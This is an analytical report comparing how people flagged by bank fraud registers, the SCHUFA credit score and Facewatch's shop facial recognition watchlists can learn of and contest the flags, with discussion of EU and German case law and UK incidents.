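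COSMIC covers three risks in business banking: shell companies, fraudulent trade finance, and money for weapons of mass destruction. Most of its subjects are therefore companies, though a bank's refusal can ruin their owners. A bank may share information about a customer only if the customer shows enough of the defined warning signs. It can ask another bank about the customer or, if the signs are more serious, volunteer what it knows. If it has reported the customer to the authorities and decided to end the relationship, it can also place an alert on a watchlist for the other banks. Sharing was voluntary at launch, and MAS planned to make some of it compulsory and admit more banks later.

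The statute protects a bank from civil lawsuits over what it shares if it acted in good faith and with reasonable care. In return, the bank must keep the information confidential and use it only to assess financial crime risks. MAS also expects a bank not to drop a customer based on COSMIC information alone. Before closing an account, the bank must assess the risk itself and give the customer an adequate opportunity to explain the suspicious activity.

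The bank must listen to the customer before closing the account, which makes this duty more useful than most rights to complain. Its weakness is that the customer doesn't know what the other bank wrote. A trading company can explain why a payment went through three countries, but it can't correct another bank's claim that it has no real office if nobody tells it about that claim.

### Notice, proof, appeal and liability compared

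| | Dutch registers | Cifas | COSMIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | By the time the bank first shares the entry, with exceptions for investigations | General warning in application forms; a copy of the data on request | None of the flag itself, but questions about the activity before an account closes |
| Proof | Facts that could support a criminal court's finding of guilt | Reasonable grounds, with clear, relevant and rigorous evidence | Enough of the defined warning signs |
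| Outside appeal | Kifid, the data protection authority or a court | Cifas, then the ombudsman or a court | No dedicated appeal |
| Liability | Contributor and list user both liable for breaches | Ombudsman can award compensation; partial shield in law | Shield for good faith and reasonable care |

On paper, the Dutch rules are better for flagged people than COSMIC's in every respect compared here, except that COSMIC gives customers a chance to explain before they lose their accounts. Dutch banks may hear the customer's side first, and the protocol suggests that a careful investigation can require it, but they don't have to if they consider the facts clear.

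Singapore's strict bank secrecy law helps justify its broad legal protection for banks, which needed permission to tell each other anything about their customers. British experience suggests that firms will share information without such broad protection. A 2023 Act protects regulated British firms from claims for breach of confidence when they share customer information to fight economic crime, but data protection law still applies to them. Members filed a record number of cases in 2025 under those rules. More than 160 Dutch institutions joined a scheme that makes them liable for their breaches, although few of the people they list are likely to sue.

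### Notice and the ban on tipping off

Banks that suspect money laundering must report it to the authorities. In all three countries, revealing that report to the customer, which lawyers call tipping off, can be an offence. Bank staff may be prosecuted for saying too much but risk only a complaint for saying too little, so they have good reason to stay silent about everything.

As in the United States, the ban covers the report to the authorities but not every fact related to it, so ABN AMRO's letters could name the suspicious payment.

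In the Venlo case, the bank blocked the account about two and a half hours after the money arrived, and the letter announcing the eight-year listing came 13 days later. By then the money was gone and the customer knew that the bank suspected him, so the letter could hardly have tipped him off. Most listings that follow a blocked account are probably like this.

The argument for secrecy is much stronger when investigators are still looking for other people. The Dutch protocol gives the example of a mortgage applicant with forged payslips who may belong to a larger group that includes brokers, valuers and notaries. Such applicants often approach several lenders at once, so the first lender needs to warn the others quickly. An early letter to the applicant could alert the whole group, so a delay makes sense. But the bank's security department decides on the delay and records the reasons itself,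 and nobody outside the bank has to approve a long one.

Telling customers they have been listed is harder under COSMIC, because a bank places a customer on the watchlist after reporting them, and disclosing the listing would reveal the report. Banks must let customers explain, which partly avoids this problem because a bank can ask about a payment as part of its ordinary checks. A better design would separate the shared flag from the report, as the Dutch and British systems do.

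British banks must normally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation when they close a payment account whose contract was made on or after 28 April 2026. The exceptions include suspected serious crime, so many people with fraud markers will get neither.

### When software raises the suspicion

The Dutch protocol assumes that a trained investigator decides on a question and a method, gathers facts, perhaps hears the customer, and has a colleague check the decision. But software increasingly picks the accounts to investigate. A mule-detection model can flag an account within seconds for resembling accounts that criminals have used. Resemblance alone wouldn't meet the Dutch standard, so an investigator has to find concrete facts about the customer.

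A bank that uses software to flag accounts risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a model flags accounts where money arrives and leaves again within minutes, and an investigator then cites that pattern in one of them as evidence of fraud. The pattern is why the model flagged the account, and every innocent account it flagged shows the same pattern. Only something the model didn't use, such as a payment from a phone that the customer admits having, adds new evidence. Kifid's reasoning in the Venlo case mixed the two kinds of evidence, and a bank that relies on software would do well to separate them in its files.

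Human review of every accusation is affordable. If an investigator spent one hour at £40 on each of the 444,000 cases filed with Cifas in 2025, the total would be about £18 million, less than 1% of the losses that Cifas says its members prevented. The difficulty is the far larger number of alerts that never become filings. Staff must clear these quickly, and they come to expect that most can be closed or confirmed at a glance.

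Institutions that consult these lists also automate their checks. The Dutch protocol lets software search the external register, but after a hit a person must still compare the details and get the explanation for the listing. This is a stronger safeguard than a general requirement for human involvement because it specifies the steps the person must take. Those steps are hard to complete in seconds, so lenders that promise a decision that quickly may be tempted to end an application after a hit without formally refusing it. The EU's general rules on automated decisions also apply.

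Generative AI makes the evidence less reliable. Cifas says AI is helping to accelerate fraud, and a convincing forged payslip or cloned voice can make it look as if an innocent person submitted a false application. A correct name, address and date of birth on a forged document are weak evidence of who sent it.

People who contest a flag also use AI. In May 2026, Kifid's chair told financial advisers that people judge the complaints it receives, and warned that complaints written with AI may cite the wrong laws or nonexistent rulings (Ruinaard, 2026, *Inzichten uit de Kifid-klachtpraktijk*). A chatbot can help someone who can't afford a lawyer write a clear complaint. But the man in Venlo lost partly because his statements contradicted each other, and a chatbot that fills gaps in a customer's story with plausible details could create the same problem.

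## The SCHUFA credit score and the European right to contest automated decisions

SCHUFA is a private company that collects payment records and calculates how likely each person is to pay. Huertas (2026), in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, puts its coverage at more than 68 million people in Germany, nearly the whole adult population. A German bank that asks SCHUFA about an applicant gets a score, and for years nobody would explain that score to the applicant. By contrast, a Dutch bank that finds an applicant in the fraud registers must ask the bank that made the entry to explain it. SCHUFA does much the same job as the American credit bureaus, but EU law restricts decisions that software makes alone, while American credit reporting law does not.

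### When software may decide alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a ban that firms must obey even if nobody complains.

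A firm may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, and the Court expects these to include at least the same rights. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

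These rights are procedural. The firm normally has a month to respond, may reach the same result, and doesn't have to keep a loan or flat available in the meantime.

### A score that nobody had decided on

The first big test came from a woman identified in court papers as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly described its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

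The lender could not have helped her much either, because it had her score but did not know how it was calculated. According to Blasek's (2025) conference slides, SCHUFA derived six industry scores from more than 250 criteria, and an applicant who asked how they worked got no real answer from the bank or from SCHUFA.

OQ complained to the data protection authority in Hesse in October 2018. It rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled in her favour, holding that "decision" is a broad term that covers the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated, and its effect was significant because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating it is therefore itself a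 decision that Article 22 prohibits unless one of the exceptions applies.

The Court's main argument was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank would have none to give. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply.

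Whether the ruling applies depends on how the lender uses the score, and an applicant can't see that. The ruling also meant that SCHUFA needed a legal basis for creating scores. The German law on scoring regulated only their use, and the Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it provided one.

### Insolvency records and the six-month limit

The Court ruled the same day on how long SCHUFA could keep flags about old insolvencies. SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies* (2023) covers both judgments. At the end of a personal insolvency, a German court can release the debtor from the remaining debts. The courts publish the release in an online register and delete the entry after six months so that the person can start again. SCHUFA copied these entries and kept them for three years.

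The Court held that a credit agency may not keep such data longer than the public register does. It left the German judges to decide whether an agency may hold its own copy even during the six months that the register keeps the data. SCHUFA had already cut its limit from three years to six months in the spring of 2023, soon after the Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had argued against the three-year limit.

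The new limit on how long SCHUFA can keep copied records may have helped more people than anything else in the litigation, because SCHUFA applied it to people who had never complained. Unlike the sealing of eviction cases in Illinois, it also ties how long a copy is kept to how long its source is kept.

The principle doesn't apply to every debt. In December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that SCHUFA need not delete the record of a default as soon as the person pays, even though the public register of debtors removes people once they pay. Two months earlier, the BGH's *Zulässigkeit der Übermittlung der Positivdaten durch einen Mobilfunkdiensteanbieter an die SCHUFA* (2025) found that a requested ban on a phone company sending SCHUFA its customers' contract data was too broad, because it would also have covered lawful transfers to prevent fraud.

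### What counts as an explanation

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer called CK a contract for about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her score was good, according to recent-ecl's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Such a refusal is hard to contest without knowing how the credit check led to it.

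In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, would not be enough because neither is concise and intelligible (Mondaq, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*). The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

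A German regional court had ordered something very similar in the first half of 2025. In LG Bayreuth (2025), it told a scoring company to state, for each score it had sent to a bank, what the score would have been without each item of data. Removing one item at a time can miss the effect of similar items. Suppose a woman has two old defaults and a score of 80. Removing either default alone leaves the score at 80, because the other is enough to hold it down, but removing both would raise it to 95. The judges anticipated this and ordered the company to group similar items that make no difference individually. This kind of answer is more useful than a list of weights because it shows which entry is worth disputing. However, it was a first-instance ruling and doesn't bind other courts.

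Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court left room for that defence, but a company that wants to withhold information must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person gets to see. The Court also found that an Austrian rule generally excluding access where a trade secret was at stake violated EU law (datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). Someone still has to complain to the authority or go to court before this review happens, and few people will do that over a €10 phone contract.

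### When an employee looks at the score

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and argue that a human had decided. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities ruled out this simple workaround. Human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data.

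*OQ* makes it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having staff click through each decision, because the test is how strongly the lender relies on the score in practice. If two banks each review 1,000 applicants with low scores, staff at one might approve 20, while staff at the other ask about income and savings and approve 400. The first bank looks like the lenders in OQ's case, even if its staff formally make each decision. The second probably falls outside Article 22. No court has said where between those two approval rates Article 22 stops applying, and banks don't publish such figures.

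Applicants at the second bank get a fairer hearing, but under this test the 600 it still refuses may lose the right to have SCHUFA explain a score that clearly counted against them. The employee can explain their own reasons but not SCHUFA's calculation, which is the gap the Court set out to close.

Even a well-meaning reviewer may add little to an automated decision. In So's experiment on tenant screening, a risk score influenced landlords far more than the records behind it did, and a bank employee who sees only a score has even less basis for questioning it.

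### The October 2026 rulings

On 21 October 2026 the BGH decided how an applicant can prove that the score was responsible. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) gives the facts of the case. In 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of every score it had passed on in the previous year. For enquiries from the same bank, his probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain the difference. A court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to explain more, and SCHUFA appealed.

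The BGH set that order aside because the Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed him. It held that the right to an explanation exists only if a third party relied mainly on the score in a decision about a contract. But it made this much easier to prove than several higher regional courts had. If SCHUFA sent a firm a score, and that firm or an affiliate made an adverse decision at around the same time, courts will presume that the score was the main reason unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this.

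It seems right that SCHUFA should have to prove how a lender used its score, since SCHUFA can ask the lender and the applicant can't. The German Federal Court of Justice (BGH) rejected an argument based on banks' legal duty to assess credit risk themselves, because that duty doesn't show how much weight they give the score in practice. The American rule in *Fernandez v. RentGrow*, which makes the applicant prove that somebody read the alert, is much harsher.

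The BGH also found SCHUFA's 2023 letter inadequate. Its table rated types of data from "++" to "–" but didn't show how SCHUFA arrived at the ratings or weighed them against each other. The court held that SCHUFA must address obvious questions, such as why this man's scores jumped, and that a blanket claim of trade secrecy was not enough to justify withholding the explanation.

None of the claimants has won yet. Four cases are going back to Dresden, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption but objects that people can look into the calculation only after the loan has fallen through or the flat has gone to someone else. That is a fair criticism, though the BGH had some basis for its ruling because Article 22 itself requires a significant effect. People can still get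 a copy of their data before a refusal, but under this ruling they can't demand an account of how SCHUFA weighs it.

### Twelve criteria that people can check

SCHUFA has partly answered that objection. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a new score with twelve published criteria. According to Fiedler's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026), people can see how they did on each criterion and calculate the score themselves.

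The score people work out for themselves may not be the one a bank uses. SCHUFA reported in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about a quarter of the companies that had bought its industry scores were using the new one, and only 8 of its 100 largest score customers. It expected about half of the companies and 25 of the largest customers to be using it by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they switch. For now, someone who improves their published score may still be refused a loan because of an old score built from more than 250 criteria.

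The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) collected complaints between March and May 2026 for *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). It chose particularly striking cases, so they can't show how common any problem is. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts was upset by his score of 695. Others lost points for moving house or switching banks to save on fees. A 22-year-old complained that his short history counted as a risk.

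Not all of these are errors. A score based on payment history and the age of accounts can't reflect someone's savings, and young people may default more often than people with long records. But the complaints show that publishing the criteria lets people who once had to ask why their score was low argue about whether a house move should count at all. That question is for the public and the legislature as much as for SCHUFA.

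Correcting the inputs could still be difficult. One man wanted to correct SCHUFA's figure for how long he had lived at his address, and SCHUFA offered to do so only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. Another asked for a review and was told that the score was correct and could not be changed. German case law doesn't help much with that kind of complaint, because it treats a score as an opinion, which can't be "incorrect" the way a record of a debt can.

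### Germany's new scoring law

A new section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act came into force on 20 November 2026 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). It gives scoring the legal basis that was in doubt after *OQ*, but with conditions. Scorers may not use a person's name, age, sex, address data, social media data, bank account transactions or sensitive data such as health data. An unpaid debt that no court has confirmed and the debtor hasn't acknowledged generally counts only after two written reminders and a warning that a credit agency may be told about it, and only if the debtor doesn't dispute it. A disputed debt can still count if the arrears are serious enough to let the lender cancel the contract without notice.

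People can ask for the data and criteria behind a score, the weights of the most influential ones, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. They can also contest a decision based on the score and have a person decide. The BGH found no right in the GDPR to be told how meaningful a score is, and considered that phrase too vague for a court order. Now that the legislature has put this right in a statute, courts will have to work out what the phrase means.

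The bans have drawbacks. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, objects that an absolute ban on address and account data endangers established fraud prevention methods and also harms consumers. The ban could plausibly harm people with little credit history, since steady salary payments might count in their favour. Liberman and colleagues' simulation with Chilean data suggested that excluding sex as a factor may not help women either.

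It is less clear whom section 37a protects. In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), Germany's data protection authorities argue that the section applies directly only to automated decisions within Article 22. For other scoring, they say, companies should consider its restrictions when weighing their interests against the person's. Combined with the BGH's ruling, this could mean that the new right to see the weights also begins only after a refusal.

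For ordinary consumer loans, a different section of the same law avoids both problems. The borrower can demand human intervention whenever a credit check includes automated processing, even if the decision also has another basis. The lender must then explain the check, hear the borrower and review the decision. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit agency's information must immediately tell them what the agency reported and which database it came from. The agency must tell people within 30 days of recording that they are behind on a loan. Authorities can fine firms that fail to send these notices, and consumer associations can sue over breaches without waiting for a customer to prove harm.

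These duties don't cover phone contracts or tenancies, but they will cover many small purchases on credit because the law also extends consumer credit rules to loans under €200. iff (2026), a financial services research institute in Hamburg, considers this extension probably the most important change.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people have successfully challenged a German credit score. The government is not well placed to count them. When members of parliament asked in 2026 what it knew about credit agencies storing data they don't need, it replied that it knew only what was publicly available (Bundesregierung, 2026). Section 37a requires scorers to keep the information behind each score for a year, so a regulator could now recalculate a random sample of scores.

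### Beyond credit scores

Two other EU laws give people rights that don't depend on software deciding alone.

| | Article 86, AI Act | Article 76(5), anti-money-laundering regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it applies | A firm bases a significant decision on a high-risk AI system | A bank uses automation or AI in its customer checks |
| What the person gets | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Meaningful human involvement in a refusal or account closure, an explanation and the right to challenge it |
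| Main exclusion | Systems for detecting financial fraud | Reports of suspicious transactions |
| Start | 2 August 2026, with doubts | 10 July 2027 |

There are doubts about Article 86 because in 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and recruitment software, until 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the chapter that defines those systems but not Article 86 itself. The right to an explanation has therefore arguably existed since August, but a lender can respond that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

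Article 86 also does not help someone whose bank drops them because software identified them as a money mule, since fraud detection is exempt. Article 76(5) should help that person if the bank closes the account as part of its money laundering checks. It limits automated systems to data gathered under the regulation's rules on customer checks, and there could be an important dispute over whether a flag from a shared fraud register qualifies.

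In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that would replace Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which firms may use them. A firm could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to the change. Article 22 was still a ban with exceptions when the German authorities published their position on 26 November 2026.

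Supporters can point out that the current text leaves it debatable whether automation is ever "necessary" for a contract, since an employee could in principle decide almost any application. A shop that offers €150 in instalments within seconds can't wait for an employee to decide. Customers would keep their right to human intervention after the decision. Opponents can object that, unlike a ban, this right protects only people who complain.

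In Germany the change could also weaken the new scoring law. Section 37a adds an exception alongside those for contracts and consent, and its data restrictions are tied to that exception. If nearly every automated loan decision qualified under the contract exception instead, a scorer could argue that the ban on using address data no longer applied to it. The German authorities would still want address data excluded unless it was truly needed, but that would depend on weighing interests case by case, and an applicant would find it much harder to enforce than a ban.

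## Facewatch and shared facial recognition watchlists in shops

The European right to contest automated decisions does little for people thrown out of a shop after a facial recognition alert, because an employee takes the last step. Facewatch tells people that their rights over automated decisions don't apply to its service because a human is meaningfully involved. One of its alerts led Sainsbury's staff to ban Monia Indge by mistake. More than 125 British retailers use Facewatch, according to Tech Times UK.

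### From a shop's report to an alert

Facewatch's privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy* (April 2025 version), explains who can be listed and on what evidence. A shop that suspects someone of a crime uploads the person's image with a formal witness statement, which must show that an offence took place and that there are reasonable grounds to suspect this person. The shop can do this even if nobody has called the police. Facewatch promises to review every report before it adds the face to its list. It normally leaves out anyone who looks under 18, or 80 and over, unless they threaten someone's safety.

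Cameras at the entrance then photograph everyone who comes in. Facewatch's software turns each face into a set of measurements and compares them with those on the list. If it finds a likely match, a second program, supplied by Amazon, checks the result. The shop gets an alert if the two images are at least 99% similar or if a Facewatch analyst thinks they match. Elsewhere in the notice, Facewatch says a trained employee checks every alert, which seems to conflict with sending alerts based on the similarity score alone.

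The alert shows staff the images, the percentage, the type of offence and any warning, such as a history of violence. They are supposed to look at the person in front of them and decide whether the match is right. If they think it isn't, they click "no match" and the alert disappears. They can't see the witness statement unless their own company uploaded it, so they can judge only whether the face matches. A Dutch bank must get an explanation from the bank that made an entry, but Facewatch describes no similar requirement.

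Facewatch decides which shops receive a flag. In 2022 its chief executive told Biometric Update, a trade news site, that a flag could be shared with other subscribing stores within 8 miles in London and up to 46 miles in rural areas. A circle with a 46-mile radius covers about 6,600 square miles, roughly four-fifths of the area of Wales, so a flag could reach every large shop that a rural resident uses.

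An entry normally lasts up to 12 months after the person's last recorded incident, or two years if the incident involved a weapon, an assault causing injury or the threat of either. Each new report restarts this period.

A flag may soon lead to more than a ban. Stan (2026), in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*, reports that Facewatch plans to alert the police about four seconds after a listed person enters a shop. Civil liberties groups called the plan a "dangerous escalation".

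### What a flagged shopper has to do

Facewatch doesn't write to the people it lists. It treats the signs at shop entrances and the notice on its website as enough to inform them, so most people learn they are listed when staff tell them to leave. Staff sent Indge to a poster in the window with a QR code that led to Facewatch's website. Sainsbury's staff at Elephant and Castle did much the same with Warren Rajah, whom they mistook for a listed offender, according to Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition*.

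The shopper then asks Facewatch for any data it holds about them and proves who they are, as Rajah did with his passport. Facewatch needs a picture of the shopper's face to search its list, and proof of identity to avoid showing one person's file to another. It says it deletes the proof of identity after checking it.

If there is an entry, the person can ask Facewatch to correct or erase it. After that, they can complain to the ICO (the data protection regulator) or go to court. Unlike British bank customers, they have no ombudsman.

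Facewatch also removes an incident if the police find that there was no crime, a court finds the person not guilty, or proceedings stop. This helps only people whose case reached the police. The British Retail Consortium, a trade association, estimates that almost 5.5 million thefts from shops happen each year, according to ICO's *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026). Police received about 530,000 reports of shoplifting in the year to March 2025, Biometric Update reports. The figures come from different years, but they suggest that about nine in ten thefts are never reported to the police, so there is no case that could clear the person flagged.

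Shoppers also have little time to collect evidence. Facewatch keeps the faces its cameras detect for up to seven days, and in one part of its notice it gives 48 hours as the limit for keeping records of alerts. It can keep data longer if it expects a legal claim. Someone who spends a week working out whom to complain to may find that the record of what the system showed staff has been deleted.

### People listed for thefts they deny

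Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that wants facial recognition banned in shops, is supporting a 64-year-old woman it calls Anna. Its *My mum is “scared to go shopping alone* (2025) says that staff at a Home Bargains store accused her of stealing paracetamol worth 39p, searched her bag and confiscated her own tablets. Facewatch then listed her as a thief, and other shops in her area could act on the entry. The group says Facewatch did not independently check the shop's story. With the group's help, she complained to the ICO about both companies in June 2025. This is her side's version of a disputed incident, but even if the shop were right, a year on a shared list would be a very heavy penalty for stealing something worth 39p.

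Danielle Horan learned she was on Facewatch's watchlist only after staff had walked her out of two Home Bargains stores in Greater Manchester without explanation. Somebody had wrongly listed her for stealing about £10 of goods, according to Asian Trader's *Woman faces humiliation as falsely marked as shoplifter*, which cites the BBC. Facewatch said its technology had worked and a person in the store had made the mistake.

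A B&M store in Cardiff barred Byron Long as a thief, but the shop's CCTV, which he eventually obtained, showed him paying for his cat treats. Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*, reports that Long made the purchase on 9 April 2025 and that staff stopped him on 29 April. Facewatch's seven-day retention period had passed by then, so his proof depended on the shop's own recording. Shops commonly record over their CCTV after about 30 days. If B&M did the same, Long had ten days to learn what he was accused of, work out which visit it concerned and ask for the footage. A shop normally has a month to answer a request for personal data, so anyone in this position should ask it in writing, on the first day, to save the recording.

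Facewatch told Long that the people who submit reports "must confirm the accuracy of the information", and that it had suspended the person responsible. This is an odd defence, because Facewatch promises to review every report. A reviewer can check that the form is complete and that the pictures show the same man, but sees only what the shop sends. If a clip shows someone picking up an item but ends before they reach the till, the reviewer cannot tell from it whether they paid.

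A dishonest report would be even harder to catch. In May 2026 a former security guard at a shop that used Facewatch alleged that staff had put innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation. One person's allegation can't show how often this happens, but it is plausible, since a guard who dislikes a customer has plenty of genuine footage of that customer walking around the shop. The only evidence of theft would then be the guard's own witness statement. Facewatch could test the allegation by choosing entries at random and asking the shops for the full recording of each visit.

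### People mistaken for somebody on the list

The software sometimes flags the wrong person. In 2024 the BBC's Newsnight reported that Home Bargains staff had searched a woman's bag, led her out and told her she was banned from every shop using the technology. GB News' *Innocent woman left horrified after being branded a shoplifter by facial recognition* adds that Facewatch later wrote to her and admitted an error. Big Brother Watch describes what appears to be the same case, in which the system misidentified a teenage girl in Manchester.

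Sainsbury's has had several cases that the companies blame on staff rather than the software. In one of them, staff also took Rajah's shopping, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender*. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* (2026) reports that Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, had to leave the East Dulwich store on 6 August 2026 after a similar mistake. Oleh Sinkevych had to leave the Canada Water store on 24 October, two weeks before staff in Bromley threw out Indge.

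Facewatch's software compares the face of a person entering a shop with photographs on the watchlist. After a match, an employee has to use a small picture to find that person among the customers, perhaps several minutes later. This human check is meant to catch the software's mistakes, but the employee, who has just read that a thief is in the shop, can also make a new mistake by picking the wrong customer. Sinkevych said the system leads staff to "switch off their own judgement". After his case and Indge's, Facewatch said it shared responsibility for making the human check work.

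A flagged person can't always tell what went wrong. TechRadar's *Shaking from head to toe*, published in October 2026, describes a woman whom staff at a Budgens store accused of stealing "loads of meat" the week before, though she hadn't been there for months. The software could have matched her to the real thief, an employee could have confused the two, or somebody could have uploaded her picture with the report. Without seeing the entry, she wouldn't know whether to ask Facewatch for a deletion or the shop for an apology.

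The offers to people in these cases were small:

| Shopper | Who made the mistake | What happened afterwards | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byron Long, B&M | The shop's report | Apology, entry deleted, £25 voucher, which he refused | Shipton |
| Woman at Home Bargains, 2024 | Facewatch | Letter admitting the error | GB News |
| Warren Rajah, Sainsbury's | Staff | Apology, £75 voucher | The Independent |
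| Matt Arnold, Sainsbury's | Staff | Store switched the system off | IBTimes UK |
| Oleh Sinkevych, Sainsbury's | Staff | Apology, £150 voucher, which he refused | Tech Times UK |
| Monia Indge, Sainsbury's | Staff | Apology after ten days, £150 voucher | Tech Times UK |

Another drawback of a voucher is that the person can spend it only with the company that humiliated them. British data protection law lets people sue for distress as well as financial loss, but few would pay a lawyer to find out how much compensation they could get for being wrongly removed from a shop. Indge, who has terminal cancer, said that she had lost time.

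Newspapers and campaigners chose these cases, so they can't show how common the mistakes are. Big Brother Watch said in May 2026 that 21 innocent people had contacted it in the past year. Biometric Update reports that Facewatch was sending over 10,000 alerts a week by July 2025, or more than half a million a year at that rate. The true number of people wrongly flagged must be larger than 21, though retailers could fairly point out that 21 is a tiny share of the alerts. Most people who are thrown out of a shop don't write to a campaign group, and some who were wrongly listed haven't been back to the shops since.

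### What 99.98% accuracy leaves out

Facewatch says that its system is 99.98% accurate, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026). The figure could mean at least two very different things.

Suppose 5,000 people visit a shop each day, 5 of them are on the list, and the system recognises all 5. If 99.98% is the share of unlisted visitors whom the system correctly ignores, it wrongly flags 1 in 5,000 of them. The shop then gets about one false alert and five correct ones a day, so one alert in six is false. If only one listed person visits each day, half the alerts are false. Two hundred such shops would get about 200 false alerts a day.

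If instead 99.98% is the share of alerts that are correct, only 1 alert in 5,000 is false. A shop with five alerts a day would see a false one roughly every 1,000 days, and 200 such shops together would see one every five days. Staff would be right to trust such a system, whereas staff using the first system should expect about one alert in six to be false. Anyone deciding whether to install these cameras in a shop needs to know what the 99.98% measures.

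The percentage staff see on an alert differs from both versions. A similarity of 99% means the software rates two images as very alike. It doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that they show the same person, because that chance also depends on how many listed people enter the shop.

The larger problem is that the cases of Long, Rajah and most of the others would count as successes under either reading. The software correctly matched Long to the picture that B&M had uploaded. By Sainsbury's and Facewatch's account, it also correctly recognised the person whom staff then confused with Rajah. Both ejections would therefore have happened even if the system had produced no false alerts.

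Wrongful entries could easily cause more unjustified alerts than software errors do. If 1% of the faces on the list shouldn't be there, and those people shop as often as the rest, about 100 of every 10,000 weekly alerts would flag someone who had done nothing to justify a listing. On the more favourable reading of the 99.98% figure, software errors would add 2. The 1% is a guess, and nobody outside Facewatch can replace it with a real number until someone audits the entries against the evidence. Staff mistakes would need a separate count, for example by asking shops to record everyone they stop and whether that person was the one in the alert.

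### The regulator's 2023 letter

The ICO looked into Facewatch after Big Brother Watch complained about it. On 9 February 2022 the ICO told the company that, in using people's data, it had failed to balance its own and the shops' interests against people's rights. The ICO (2023) repeated this in a letter of 28 March 2023 that closed the case. The ICO listed breaches of the rules on fairness and transparency, limiting what data is used for and how long firms keep it, and handling biometric and criminal data. It also cited the special protection that children are meant to have under the law.

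Facewatch sent more information in March and November 2022, and the ICO then decided that no action was needed. Most of the changes Facewatch had agreed to make are blacked out in the published letter. Bonner (2023), then the ICO's deputy commissioner, described some of them in a public statement. Facewatch would collect less data by concentrating on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences. It had appointed a data protection officer, and it would keep vulnerable people off the list. According to Biometric Update, an ICO official also mentioned putting up more signs, sharing fewer offenders' details and sending fewer alerts.

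Big Brother Watch says that Chris Philp, then policing minister, met Facewatch privately during the investigation and lobbied for favourable treatment. That doesn't show that lobbying changed the result, and the ICO's stated reason was the improvements. That reason is weak, because the ICO accepted that some of the improvements were still to come. It recommended that Facewatch audit its own policies regularly, but did not publish any test of whether the watchlist had become more accurate.

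Facewatch tells customers on its compliance page that the ICO was satisfied it had a legitimate purpose. But Biometric Update reports that in May 2023 the ICO added to Bonner's statement that the decision was "not a blanket approval", and asked Facewatch to stop using the ICO's logo in promotional material.

Anna's case is the clearest challenge to the 2023 outcome. Her lawyer, Alex Lawrence-Archer, argues that the ICO told Facewatch to use the technology only against serious or repeat offenders, and that a case involving 39p of paracetamol meets neither condition. The 2025 privacy notice mentions neither condition and allows entries for anyone whom a shop reasonably suspects of an unlawful act. Facewatch may apply the stricter test when it decides which entries to share, but a shopper couldn't tell from the notice.

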